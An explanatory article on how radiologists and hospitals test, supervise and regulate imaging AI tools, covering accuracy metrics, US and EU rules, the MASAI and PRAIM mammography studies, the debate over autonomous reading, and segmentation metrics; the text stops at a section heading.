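# Clinician oversight of AI in medical imaging: testing, local adjustment and rules for relying on AI readings

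## What imaging AI produces and who answers for the reading

Clinician oversight of AI in medical imaging is the work radiologists and their departments do to choose, test, supervise and sometimes overrule software that analyses X-rays, CT scans, MRI scans and other medical images. Radiologists are the physicians who interpret these images and write the reports that other doctors act on. An AI reading is the software's output for one examination, which may be a flag, a score, a marked region, a measurement or a few sentences of draft report.

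Most imaging AI tools do one narrow job. A tool built to find clots in the lung arteries won't flag a tumour in the same scan, so its users have to know what it looks for and how often it gets that wrong. They also have to know who is answerable when a patient is harmed.

### One CT scan, from scanner to signed report

When a patient arrives at an emergency department short of breath, the doctor may suspect a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in a lung artery, and order a CT scan with contrast dye. A technologist times the injection so that the dye fills the lung arteries during the scan, which produces several hundred cross-sectional images. A clot shows up as a dark gap in the bright dye.

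The scanner sends the images to the hospital's digital archive, and the scan joins the worklist, the queue of examinations waiting for a radiologist. Routing software also sends a copy to the AI tool if the scan meets preset criteria, such as an adult patient, a chest scan or the use of contrast dye. The tool checks that it can use the images, analyses them and sends back its reading, usually within minutes. Depending on the product, the reading moves the scan up the worklist, appears as extra images beside the originals, or appears as text in the reporting software.

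The radiologist opens the scan, follows the arteries through the slices, compares the scan with earlier ones, dictates the findings and signs. The signature makes the draft the final report, which the emergency doctor uses to decide whether to give blood thinners.

A radiologist may read a scan without an AI reading for several reasons. The routing rule may miss the scan because the technologist picked an unusual protocol name. The tool may reject the images as too blurred, or its reading may arrive after the radiologist has signed the report. In each case the worklist shows no flag, just as it does when the tool has analysed a scan and not flagged it. A radiologist who cannot tell these cases apart may take the missing flag as reassurance when no AI reading was available.

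### The kinds of reading

Triage tools sort the worklist, which changes when a radiologist reads each scan. In the example, the tool would move the scan to the top of the queue and perhaps send an alert to someone's phone. A false alarm mainly makes other patients' scans wait longer. A miss leaves the scan in its ordinary place in the queue, which does limited harm as long as the radiologist reads unflagged scans as carefully as flagged ones.

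Detection tools mark suspicious regions, for instance by drawing a box around a possible clot. The radiologist has to check the marked location as well as whether the patient has the condition. If the patient has a clot in the left lung and the tool has boxed a harmless vein in the right, a count of correctly flagged scans will still include this one.

Characterisation tools also suggest what a lesion is. If the same CT scan shows a small lung nodule, such a tool might score how likely the nodule is to be cancer. An error in that score could affect whether the patient has a biopsy or waits for a repeat scan.

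Other tools take measurements. When a patient has a large clot, for example, a tool can compare the widths of the two main heart chambers to help doctors judge whether the right side of the heart is under strain. The result looks precise even when the software has measured the wrong slice. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) classified 1,016 US authorizations and found that this kind of work, called quantitative image analysis, was the most common use, though its share had recently declined.

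Tools that draft report text are the hardest to check. A single draft can contain a correct finding, an invented one and a left-right mix-up, and it can also omit something important. The radiologist has to verify each sentence and then search the images for anything the draft left out, which may use up the time the draft saved. The accuracy terms below are suited to tools with yes-or-no outputs and are hard to apply to free text.

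### Score, threshold and the four kinds of result

An imaging AI tool usually gives each examination a score, with higher scores indicating that disease is more likely, and flags the examination if the score reaches a set threshold. If a tool for detecting blood clots has a threshold of 0.60, it flags a scan that scores 0.62 but not one that scores 0.58, although the scores are almost the same. A score of 0.62 can be read as a 62% chance of a clot only if someone has checked that about 62% of scans with that score actually show one.

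Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a clot-detection tool analyses CT scans from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a pulmonary embolism. The tool flags 90 of those 100, along with 45 patients who have no clot.

| | Clot | No clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of examined patients who have the disease, here 10%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whose examinations the tool flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whose examinations the tool does not flag, here 855 of 900, or 95%.

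Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from patients whose true disease status is known, but a radiologist reading a flagged examination does not know it and wants to know how likely the flag is to be correct. Positive predictive value (PPV) measures this as the share of flagged examinations that truly show the disease. Here it is 90 of 135, or 67%, so one flag in three is a false alarm even though the tool has a specificity of 95%. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged examinations that are truly free of the disease, here 855 of 865, or 98.8%.

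The NPV makes the tool look slightly better than it is. Because 90% of these patients had no clot, a program that never flagged anyone would have an NPV of 90%. The tool lowers the chance of a clot in an unflagged patient from 10% to about 1.2%, which is useful, but it still misses ten of every hundred clots.

PPV depends heavily on who gets scanned:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

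With the figures above, PPV is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.045), or 67%. If the hospital then runs the same tool on chest scans ordered for other reasons, where only 2% of patients have a clot, 1,000 scans will include 20 patients with clots and 980 without. The tool flags 18 of the 20 and 49 of the 980. PPV drops to 27%, so nearly three in four flags are false, even though the software hasn't changed. The real drop could be larger, because the calculation assumes sensitivity stays at 90%, and unsuspected clots are often small and hard to see.

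Every number here also depends on how someone decided which 100 patients in the table had a clot. The evidence for that decision is the reference standard, the best available answer against which to judge a reading. For a tumour it may be a biopsy, while for a clot it is more often a panel of experts who reread the scan, perhaps with later follow-up of the patient. Using the original radiologist's report instead costs less but distorts the count, because a clot that both the radiologist and the tool missed is recorded as a correct negative, and a clot that only the tool caught is recorded as a false alarm.

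### How many tools there are

Radiology accounts for most of the medical AI that has reached the US market. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medical device may be sold, publishes a list of authorized devices that use AI. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed the 1,430 records on it with decisions up to 31 December 2025 and found 1,094 (76.5%) under the FDA's radiology panel. Radiology's share peaked at 85.5% in 2020–2022 and fell to 77.5% in 2023–2025, while the number of radiology records rose from 347 to 614. The full list had 1,614 devices by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026).

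These counts of authorizations are a poor measure of use. A new version of an old product counts again if it went through a new submission, and no record shows whether any hospital bought it. The radiology total also includes software that plans radiation treatment or manages images, which does not return a diagnosis. The list omits software outside device regulation, and the FDA does not call it comprehensive, according to GigHz (2026), a software company whose founder led a separate count with the same totals.

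### Who answers in the United States

The radiologist who signs the report is ultimately responsible for the diagnosis in it. *Human and Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review, reports that the legal analyses it covers take this position even when an AI system contributed to the diagnosis. The review draws on twelve publications with a European slant and does not survey court rulings, so it is better evidence of what the profession expects than of how a US malpractice case would end.

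But a radiologist in the middle of a shift cannot inspect the tool's training data or test it on a thousand scans, so other people have to answer for the tool's condition when it reaches the reading room.

The manufacturer answers to the FDA. It submits the tool for a stated intended use, which sets out the finding, the type of image, the patients and the task the tool supports. Of the 1,430 records that Lee and Youn analysed, 96.2% came through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Another 37 took the De Novo route, for new kinds of device with no suitable predecessor, and 17 went through premarket approval, the most demanding route. According to an FDA statement in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*, the agency's review covers overall safety and effectiveness,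 including whether the studies were diverse enough for the intended use.

So clearance has edges. If the FDA cleared a tool to move suspicious scans up the queue, a radiologist who treats the absence of a flag as proof that there is no clot is using it for a job the agency never reviewed. US law generally leaves physicians free to use a device outside its cleared purpose, which doctors call off-label use, but the manufacturer's test results may then no longer apply, and the practice has to find its own evidence. (Separate rules govern changes to the cleared tool itself.)

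Clearance also leaves open how a department should run the tool after buying it. The main US guidance on this is a new practice parameter for imaging AI, written jointly by the American College of Radiology (ACR), the principal professional body of US radiologists, and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). The ACR (2026) announced that its Council had approved the parameter. According to AuntMinnie's *SIIM* (2026), the Council adopted it in May and also backed the development of an accreditation programme that month.

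A practice parameter of the American College of Radiology is a policy statement and has no force of law. A preview text of the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which may differ in wording from the version the College's Council adopted, warns against using such documents to establish a legal standard of care. Courts may still consider them, and the preview text cites a concurring opinion in the Arizona case *Stanley v. McCarver* (2003) that called specialty bodies' published guidelines useful in determining what a doctor owed a patient.

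The parameter covers all the kinds of tool described above. It also covers generative tools that the FDA does not currently regulate as devices, and recommends additional oversight for them. It does not cover scheduling or billing software, or AI that reconstructs images inside the scanner.

Its central figure is the "qualified end-user", which the preview text defines as a licensed practitioner who could interpret the images without the tool and is trained to use it, including to judge whether its output is valid. The ability to interpret the images unaided matters most, because someone who lacks it has no independent basis for disagreeing with the tool's flag. Practice may also fall short of this requirement. Lee and Youn point out that emergency physicians or neurologists may be the main people acting on a triage tool that the FDA classifies under radiology. An emergency doctor who gets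 the alert on a phone and starts treatment before any radiologist has looked at the scan may well fall outside the definition.

The parameter assigns the remaining work to a governance group, the people in a practice who approve, test, monitor and withdraw its AI tools. According to the preview text, the group should include a radiologist and others who help run the system. Medical physicists may check that the scanners produce the kind of images the tool needs. Information technology staff make sure scans reach the tool and readings are linked to the right patient, data scientists help determine how many examinations a local test needs, and lawyers advise on what the FDA clearance covers. A manufacturer should have no part in decisions about its own product, and a clinician who requests a tool should not make the decision on it.

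According to the College's announcement, the group must keep an inventory of every tool in use, with its version and intended use, carry out local acceptance testing before deployment, and monitor the tools, with rules for when to stop using them. The preview text also encourages manufacturers to show whether a scan is still being processed, has been processed or was rejected, and why, which would clear up the missing-flag problem described earlier.

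This is a lot to ask of a rural practice with four radiologists. The American College of Radiology's *Practice Parameters and Technical Standards Development and Revision Handbook* says that such documents should be achievable for small and rural practices. Whether those practices can meet this one will depend on how much outside help they can get.

### Who answers in the European Union

In the EU, AI in a medical device has to satisfy both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer must put the device through a conformity assessment before sale, and for most diagnostic software an independent body has to take part. The AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI-enabled medical devices, according to Taylor Wessing (2026),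 another law firm.

The AI Act requires human oversight and splits responsibility for it between the provider (normally the manufacturer) and the deployer (here the hospital). According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively in use, through product features, measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output in any particular case, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it.

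For the clot tool, this would mean at least that a radiologist can sign a report that contradicts the flag, and that the department can switch the tool off without disabling the worklist. The hospital's duties come from Article 26. According to Compliance Kit's compliance guide, *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A trainee who spots a run of false flags but has no power to get the tool suspended lacks the necessary authority.

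The AI Act's high-risk obligations do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the change delays the high-risk obligations for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until then, a European hospital works under the device rules and a softer AI Act duty, which the Omnibus also rewrote, to take measures that support its staff's understanding of AI.

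Some tools will remain exempt even after the 2028 deadline. According to Cooley, a manufacturer that has lawfully placed at least one unit of a model on the market before then can keep supplying that model without meeting the new obligations until it significantly changes the design, at which point they apply in full. A clot tool that went on sale in 2027 could therefore be exempt from the oversight rules for years, and its manufacturer would have a reason to delay a redesign that might help patients.

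The roles of the AI Act and the medical device rules may also change. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit AI Act requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. According to Taylor Wessing, a December 2025 Commission proposal would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI.

The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* raises a more basic objection to Article 14. The Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias. The paper argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. The objection seems right for radiology, because a manufacturer can warn about over-reliance in the manual, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist must read per shift.

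## Deciding how much the AI may do before a clinician looks

A department that buys an imaging AI tool has to decide when its radiologists will see the AI reading and whether a radiologist will look at every examination. The same software can serve as a second opinion in one hospital and as the only reader in another. These decisions determine which errors a clinician can still catch.

### From second opinion to sole reader

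In the most cautious arrangement, the radiologist reads the examination before seeing the AI reading. If the tool misses a tumour, the patient is no worse off than without the tool, because the radiologist has already searched the images unaided. When the tool flags a tumour that the radiologist missed, the radiologist has another chance to find it. Tumours are still missed when both overlook them or when the radiologist dismisses a correct flag. This arrangement takes more time, because the tool can only add to the radiologist's work.

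ScreenTrustCAD, a breast screening study, kept the software and the radiologists further apart. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists read without seeing the AI result, and any mammogram that scored above a preset level went to a consensus conference even if no radiologist had picked it out. (At a consensus conference, radiologists decide together whether to recall a woman for more tests.)

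Other tools show their reading alongside the images from the start. This is quicker, and the radiologist has all the images and can in principle still catch any error. But the department no longer knows what the radiologist would have concluded alone, so it can't easily tell whether an error in the report came from the software or the radiologist. Automation bias is also a bigger risk, since a box drawn on one lung may pull attention away from the other.

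When the AI orders the worklist, a radiologist still reads everything, so a miss delays the report, though with a brain haemorrhage the delay alone can do serious harm. The benefit is shorter waits for urgent patients. SimonMed (2026), a US chain of outpatient imaging centres, says that its average time to report an X-ray showing a fracture fell by 83.8%, from about two days to under eight hours, after it brought in AI ordering. Its study covers more than 510,000 X-rays, but it compares 2022 with 2025, so the figure also includes the effect of anything else that changed in those years. Reports on X-rays without a fracture also got faster. Reordering alone can't speed up both groups, because moving one patient forward moves another back, so something else probably changed as well.

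Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Programmes can also use AI scores to choose which mammograms need both, so that only one radiologist reads those with low scores. That radiologist can still catch a cancer the AI scored too low, but if they miss it, nobody will know whether a second radiologist would have seen it.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study, compared two versions of a commercial tool. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the newer version to 93.5%. If only top-scored mammograms went to two radiologists, the other 6.5% to 12.9% of those cancers would depend on a single reader.

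At its most autonomous, the AI closes examinations it reads as normal without a radiologist looking at them. Radiologists review only the examinations it flags, so they see its false alarms but not its misses. A woman whose cancer it misses gets an all-clear, and the error is discovered when she finds a lump or returns for her next screening, if at all.

### MASAI: one radiologist or two

The best evidence on any of these arrangements comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, so a radiologist looked at every mammogram in the trial.

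*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a later analysis in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%, with 44% less reading work.

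The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, because finding more cancers at screening is not enough to show that the arrangement is safe. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group.

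MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that AI support was not worse by more than a chosen margin of 20%. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end lies just inside the margin, so the trial met its goal. It did not show that AI support prevents interval cancers, because the data fit anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Some coverage went further, including a report by ecancer, an oncology news site, that AI-supported screening "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. If the two groups were equal in size, that 12% is a difference of about eleven women.

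Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The published sensitivities almost exactly match the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so most of the rise comes from the extra cancers already reported. These cancers raise sensitivity even if some of them would never have harmed the woman. It is reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless.

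The trial tested the marks on the images and the choice between one and two readers together, so its results don't show how much each contributed to the benefit. They also provide no direct evidence about leaving the radiologist out.

### PRAIM: when radiologists choose

The German PRAIM study is much larger and closer to ordinary practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023, 260,739 of them with AI support. The software came from Vara, a Berlin company whose co-founder Stefan Bunk is the paper's second author.

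Vara's tool tagged mammograms it classified as clearly unsuspicious as "normal" in the worklist. For those it classified as highly suspicious, it had a "safety net" that followed the reader-first principle. The radiologist read the mammogram first, and the tool showed an alert and marked the suspicious area only if the radiologist called the mammogram unsuspicious.

In the AI group, the alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of these cases, 204 of which turned out to be cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the second radiologist might have caught some. Radiologists rejected the alert in the other 1,156 cases, and nobody will know how many of those were cancer until the follow-up data are in.

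In the main result, AI-supported reading found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with no higher recall rate. These figures are estimates from a statistical model, and the raw counts differ.

| Per 1,000 women screened | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw count | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
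| Women recalled, raw count | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubles the difference in detection and reverses the difference in recalls. It was necessary because the radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each mammogram, and they could already see the "normal" tag when they chose. Some read all the normal-tagged mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for difficult cases. The harder mammograms, which included more cancers, therefore tended to end up in the control group.

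Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. Their new method gave the most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on who read them and whether the tool had tagged them normal. This corrects for the known problem, but not for cases where a radiologist switched viewers because a mammogram looked worrying in a way the tag did not capture.

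Random assignment would have balanced the groups even on such factors that nobody had thought of, so PRAIM supports weaker causal claims than MASAI. The PRAIM team did check for bias with a made-up intervention that should have shown no effect. The estimated effect was 0.8%, which is reassuring, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check could have missed a moderate bias.

More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive. Its detection rate was 1.4 per 1,000 with AI and 0.8 without. The rate for invasive cancers was 5.2 with AI and 4.8 without, a difference that could be chance. PRAIM had no interval-cancer results when it was published, so it can't yet show whether finding these cancers helped the women. Both studies found more cancers with AI support in a double-reading programme, but MASAI gives stronger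 evidence that the AI caused the increase.

### How far reading without a radiologist has gone

PRAIM also gives the best public estimate of what would happen if nobody read the normal-tagged mammograms. The tool tagged 56.7% of all mammograms as normal. Radiologists found 45 cancers among those 262,055 women, or about one in 5,800. In the AI group alone, they recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the tool had tagged normal, and 20 of them had cancer. Automatically closing the normal-tagged examinations in this group would have spared 1,885 women a false alarm but missed 20 cancers, at least at that screening.

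Eisemann and colleagues modelled this scenario. Detection stayed 16.7% above the control group, recalls fell by 15% and reading work fell by 56.7%. The scenario has the same weaknesses as the study, and it assumes that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms just as they did before. It also leaves out cancers that both the tool and the radiologists missed. There may be some, since radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a normal-tagged mammogram and 30 seconds on an untagged one. The tagged mammograms were perhaps easier to read, but such short readings may also make having a radiologist read every examination a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

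In September 2026, Vara (2026) announced a European CE certificate, in Class IIb under the Medical Device Regulation, for what it calls autonomous triage. The company says its tool may report examinations without a radiologist reading them if it classifies them as clearly normal, and that at least one radiologist must read every other examination. It also says this is the world's first such certificate for breast AI. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, the certificate covers only organised population screening, not women who come in with symptoms.

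Vara is the only source for these details. The Next Web notes that Vara has not said which notified body (the independent assessor that European device law requires) issued the certificate. It also notes that PRAIM, which Vara cites as an important part of the evidence, tested AI-supported double reading, not the mode the certificate covers. Vara may have given the assessor other data, but the public evidence for letting the AI close mammograms alone is mostly the modelled scenario above.

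Vara uses a monitoring system called ATMON for oversight. It tracks changes in mammography hardware and daily performance signals at each site, and returns the site to full radiologist reading if these go outside set limits. This could detect a new scanner that distorts the scores, but it is much less suited to catching a single missed cancer, which may not be discovered for two years. The company says the system provides the human oversight that the EU's AI Act will require from August 2028. This is debatable because the Act calls for people to be able to override the output in any particular case, and in this arrangement no person sees the case.

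A certificate also doesn't oblige anyone to use the tool, and other rules can still prevent a programme from using it. In Germany's screening programme, a binding national guideline requires two radiologists to read each mammogram. Vara itself writes that programmes will not adopt autonomous triage "tomorrow". Clearance came earlier for chest X-rays. *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*, a 2022 news report, says that the company Oxipit announced EU clearance for ChestLink, which reads chest X-rays without a radiologist.

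The United States is further behind in radiology. The FDA first authorized autonomous diagnosis in 2018, with IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, but no comparable authorization appears to exist for radiology. Sectra (2026), an imaging software company promoting an autonomous chest X-ray workflow, says that FDA clearance "is being planned for selected applications". Tools that draft whole reports are also still going through the FDA process. Aidoc (2026) has an FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for one that drafts chest X-ray reports, which speeds up review but does not permit sale, and the company says that clinicians keep final approval. Radiologists use the models in Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency in Research Study* under a research protocol, and they review, edit and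 sign the drafts.

The ACR reports that FDA guidance from January 2026 keeps software that analyses medical images to recommend a diagnosis under the agency's oversight. One manufacturer has petitioned the FDA to let some detection, diagnosis and triage tools skip 510(k) clearance if their makers accept conditions such as monitoring after sale. In response, the ACR urged the agency to ensure patient safety and device effectiveness. The petition concerns how such tools reach the market, not whether they may report alone.

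### The dispute over autonomy

Pranav Rajpurkar, a medical AI researcher at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a physician-scientist at Scripps Research, have made the best-known case for giving AI some work of its own. According to the Radiological Society of North America's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, they argue that having radiologists and AI look at the same images together has had disappointing results. Radiologists sometimes follow the AI's wrong advice and sometimes ignore its good advice, and they can't reliably tell which they are doing.

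Rajpurkar and Topol propose separating the roles of the AI and the radiologist. The AI might go first and prepare the patient's history for the radiologist. The radiologist might go first and leave the AI to draft the report. Or the department could divide up the cases, with the AI handling some alone, radiologists handling others alone, and both working on the rest. Only this last option leaves some examinations with no human looking at them, and Rajpurkar calls it the most promising in *Getting Along With AI* (Orenstein, 2025). He has a commercial interest here, as co-founder of the imaging AI company a2z Radiology AI. He and Topol also want pilot programmes with openly shared results, and a clinical certification separate from FDA clearance.

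The account of the problem seems sounder than the proposed solution. PRAIM's safety net suggests that assistance can work if the alert comes after the radiologist has decided. Dividing the cases also doesn't remove misplaced trust, because someone has to write the rule that sends cases to the AI, and no second reader checks a case sent there by mistake.

At RSNA's 2025 meeting, two speakers debated whether AI can read chest X-rays alone. Saurabh Jha of the University of Pennsylvania argued that it can, because doctors no longer use chest X-rays for diagnosis and reading them no longer takes a medical degree. Warren Gefter, an emeritus radiologist at Penn Medicine, replied that current models are not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough. In an informal poll reported in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, 68.4% sided with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha, though such a poll is weak evidence of who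 was right.

Eun Kyoung Hong, a chest radiologist at Stanford, estimates that 15 to 20% of AI-generated reports contain invented or unsupported statements. When she compared four report-writing models, radiologists found between 28% and 67% of the reports acceptable, and the rate of invented content ranged from 5% to 55%. She concludes that autonomy requires "zero hallucination", consistent findings and a clear legal framework.

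No human reader meets a standard of zero errors, so a fairer test would compare the tool's errors with those of the radiologists it would replace. Hong's figures also concern software that writes text. A tool that sorts mammograms into "normal" and "not normal" doesn't write text, so it can't invent sentences, but it can miss a cancer.

Other defenders of the radiologist point to what a person adds to the examination. In 2020, the ACR and RSNA sent the FDA a letter asking it to hold off on autonomous AI. The letter stressed context and secondary findings, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. This objection still holds for chest X-rays, where a tool looking for pneumonia may not flag a broken rib or a misplaced tube. It matters less for screening mammograms, which doctors order to look for one disease.

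Nina Kottler, a radiologist and an executive at the large US practice Radiology Partners, wants AI findings to be overseen by specialists who can interpret the images independently, and says patients do not want autonomous care. She also tells Orenstein that AI is more reliable at ruling out disease where disease is rare, because its negative predictive value is high there. But even a useless tool has a high negative predictive value when disease is rare, so it is better to compare the rate of detected cancers among the women PRAIM's tool cleared (0.17 per 1,000) with the rate among all the women screened (6.2 per 1,000). This comparison favours the tool, although it counts only cancers that radiologists found.

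The arguments get cruder when money is involved. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York's 11 public hospitals, told a panel in 2026 that the hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if they took on the regulatory challenge, and that radiologists could read only the mammograms that AI found abnormal. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, answered that AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death", as Futurism reports. Neither claim fits the evidence well. PRAIM's scenario implies some missed cancers and many avoided false alarms, a trade-off that reasonable people could accept or refuse. No randomised trial has tested what Katz described.

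Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, takes a middle position that seems about right. He tells Orenstein that in some screening settings it may be best for AI to work alone on examinations that are almost certainly normal, but that a person should judge its results for detection and triage. Mammography lacks a trial in which nobody reads the normal group and researchers then, as in MASAI, count the interval cancers.

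### Writing down who watches and who may intervene

Whatever arrangement a department picks, it needs a record of who should notice a problem and what they may do about it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for this record, with an example filled in for a tool that looks for bleeding and signs of stroke on head CT scans. The example separates oversight of the single patient, of the tool across many patients, and of compliance with law and contracts.

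| | Who | What they watch | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single patient, continuously | Reporting radiologist | The AI's flags, marked regions and scores, checked against the images and the patient's history | Ignore or override the AI reading, stop displaying it, ask for a second opinion, alert the stroke or neurosurgery team |
| Many patients, weekly or monthly and after incidents or updates | Senior radiologists, safety and quality staff, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, processing times | Restrict or suspend the tool, require an update or retraining, change local protocols |
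| Compliance, at audits and after serious incidents | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, reports of harm, use outside the approved purpose | Require retraining, restrict use, withdraw certification |

Suppose that during a night shift the tool flags a haemorrhage in three patients who recently had brain surgery, and the radiologist finds no new bleeding in any of them. She overrides the flags, which protects those patients, and files a report. At the next review, a senior radiologist finds the same false flags on other shifts. The governance committee limits the tool to patients without recent surgery, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected group, tells the IT team and reports the fault to the manufacturer. Without her report, each radiologist would have kept correcting the same error alone.

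Filling in the template can expose gaps in oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied it to a hiring system, they found two official overseers, each of whom might have left the work to the other. A radiology department might find that only the clinical lead can suspend the tool and that nobody can reach the clinical lead at night. The template has not yet been shown to prevent harm, because Gaube and colleagues tried it on example cases and did not measure its effects in working hospitals.

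The head CT example also assumes that a radiologist reads every scan. If a department lets AI close normal examinations alone, the first row of the table is empty for those patients. The people in the second row then have to find the errors, but they can't use alert rates or overrides because a closed examination produces neither. They would need another check, such as having a radiologist reread a random sample of closed examinations. The department would have to decide who rereads them and how many missed findings would make it stop letting AI close examinations alone.

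## Choosing metrics and a threshold

A department has to decide how to count errors before it can say how many missed findings are too many. A metric reduces a set of right and wrong readings to one number, and two reasonable metrics can rank the same two tools in opposite orders. The department also needs a threshold, although in some products the manufacturer has already fixed it.

Two expert groups have published advice on metrics for medical images. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) presents a framework that 73 experts agreed on through a Delphi process, in which a panel answers repeated surveys and the organisers revise the proposals between rounds. The process took five workshops and nine surveys. Each part of the framework needed more than 75% agreement, and the median in the final round was 93%. *ESR Essentials* (Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues, 2025)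 gives shorter recommendations for radiologists from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics. It reports that a group of the society's experts reached consensus, but does not describe a vote.

Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an independent way to establish which metric is best, so agreement is the main support either group can offer. The two groups are not fully independent of each other, because they share an author and the later paper draws on the earlier one.

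Both groups choose metrics to suit the task. In the formulas below, TP is the number of true positives (correct flags), FP the number of false positives (false alarms), TN the number of true negatives (correct all-clears), and FN the number of false negatives (misses).

### Outlines

Some tools draw an outline around a tumour or an organ, for instance to measure its volume. The usual test compares the tool's outline with an expert's, using the Dice coefficient:

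Dice = 2 × overlapping area ÷ (area in the tool's outline + area in the expert's outline)

The Dice score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. A related measure, intersection over union (IoU), divides the area of overlap by the total area the two outlines cover. The two measures always rank outlines in the same order, and Maier-Hein and colleagues leave the choice to the user's preference.

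An error of the same size lowers Dice more for a small structure than for a large one. Suppose a tool draws a square lesion the right size but one pixel too far to the left. Dice is 0.98 if the lesion is 50 pixels wide, but 0.80 if it is 5 pixels wide.

Both groups therefore recommend adding a metric that looks at the boundary. Their usual choice is the normalised surface distance (NSD), which measures how much of each outline lies within a chosen distance of the other:

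NSD = (length of the tool's outline near the expert's + length of the expert's outline near the tool's) ÷ total length of both outlines

With a tolerance of one pixel, both lesions above score 1. The tolerance should reflect how precisely experts can draw the boundary, and Klontzas and colleagues suggest reporting scores at more than one tolerance, such as 1 mm and 3 mm. An older alternative, the Hausdorff distance, is the largest gap between the outlines, so a single stray pixel can determine the result. Using the 95th percentile of the gaps avoids this.

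A tool can also miss a lesion and still have a high Dice score. If a patient has one liver tumour covering 10,000 pixels and another covering 100, a tool that outlines the first perfectly and misses the second has a Dice score of 0.995. But the second tumour might change the treatment plan. Maier-Hein and colleagues describe this as choosing the wrong problem category, because the tester measured how well the tool outlined tumours when the clinician needed to know whether it found them all.

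### Marks on an image

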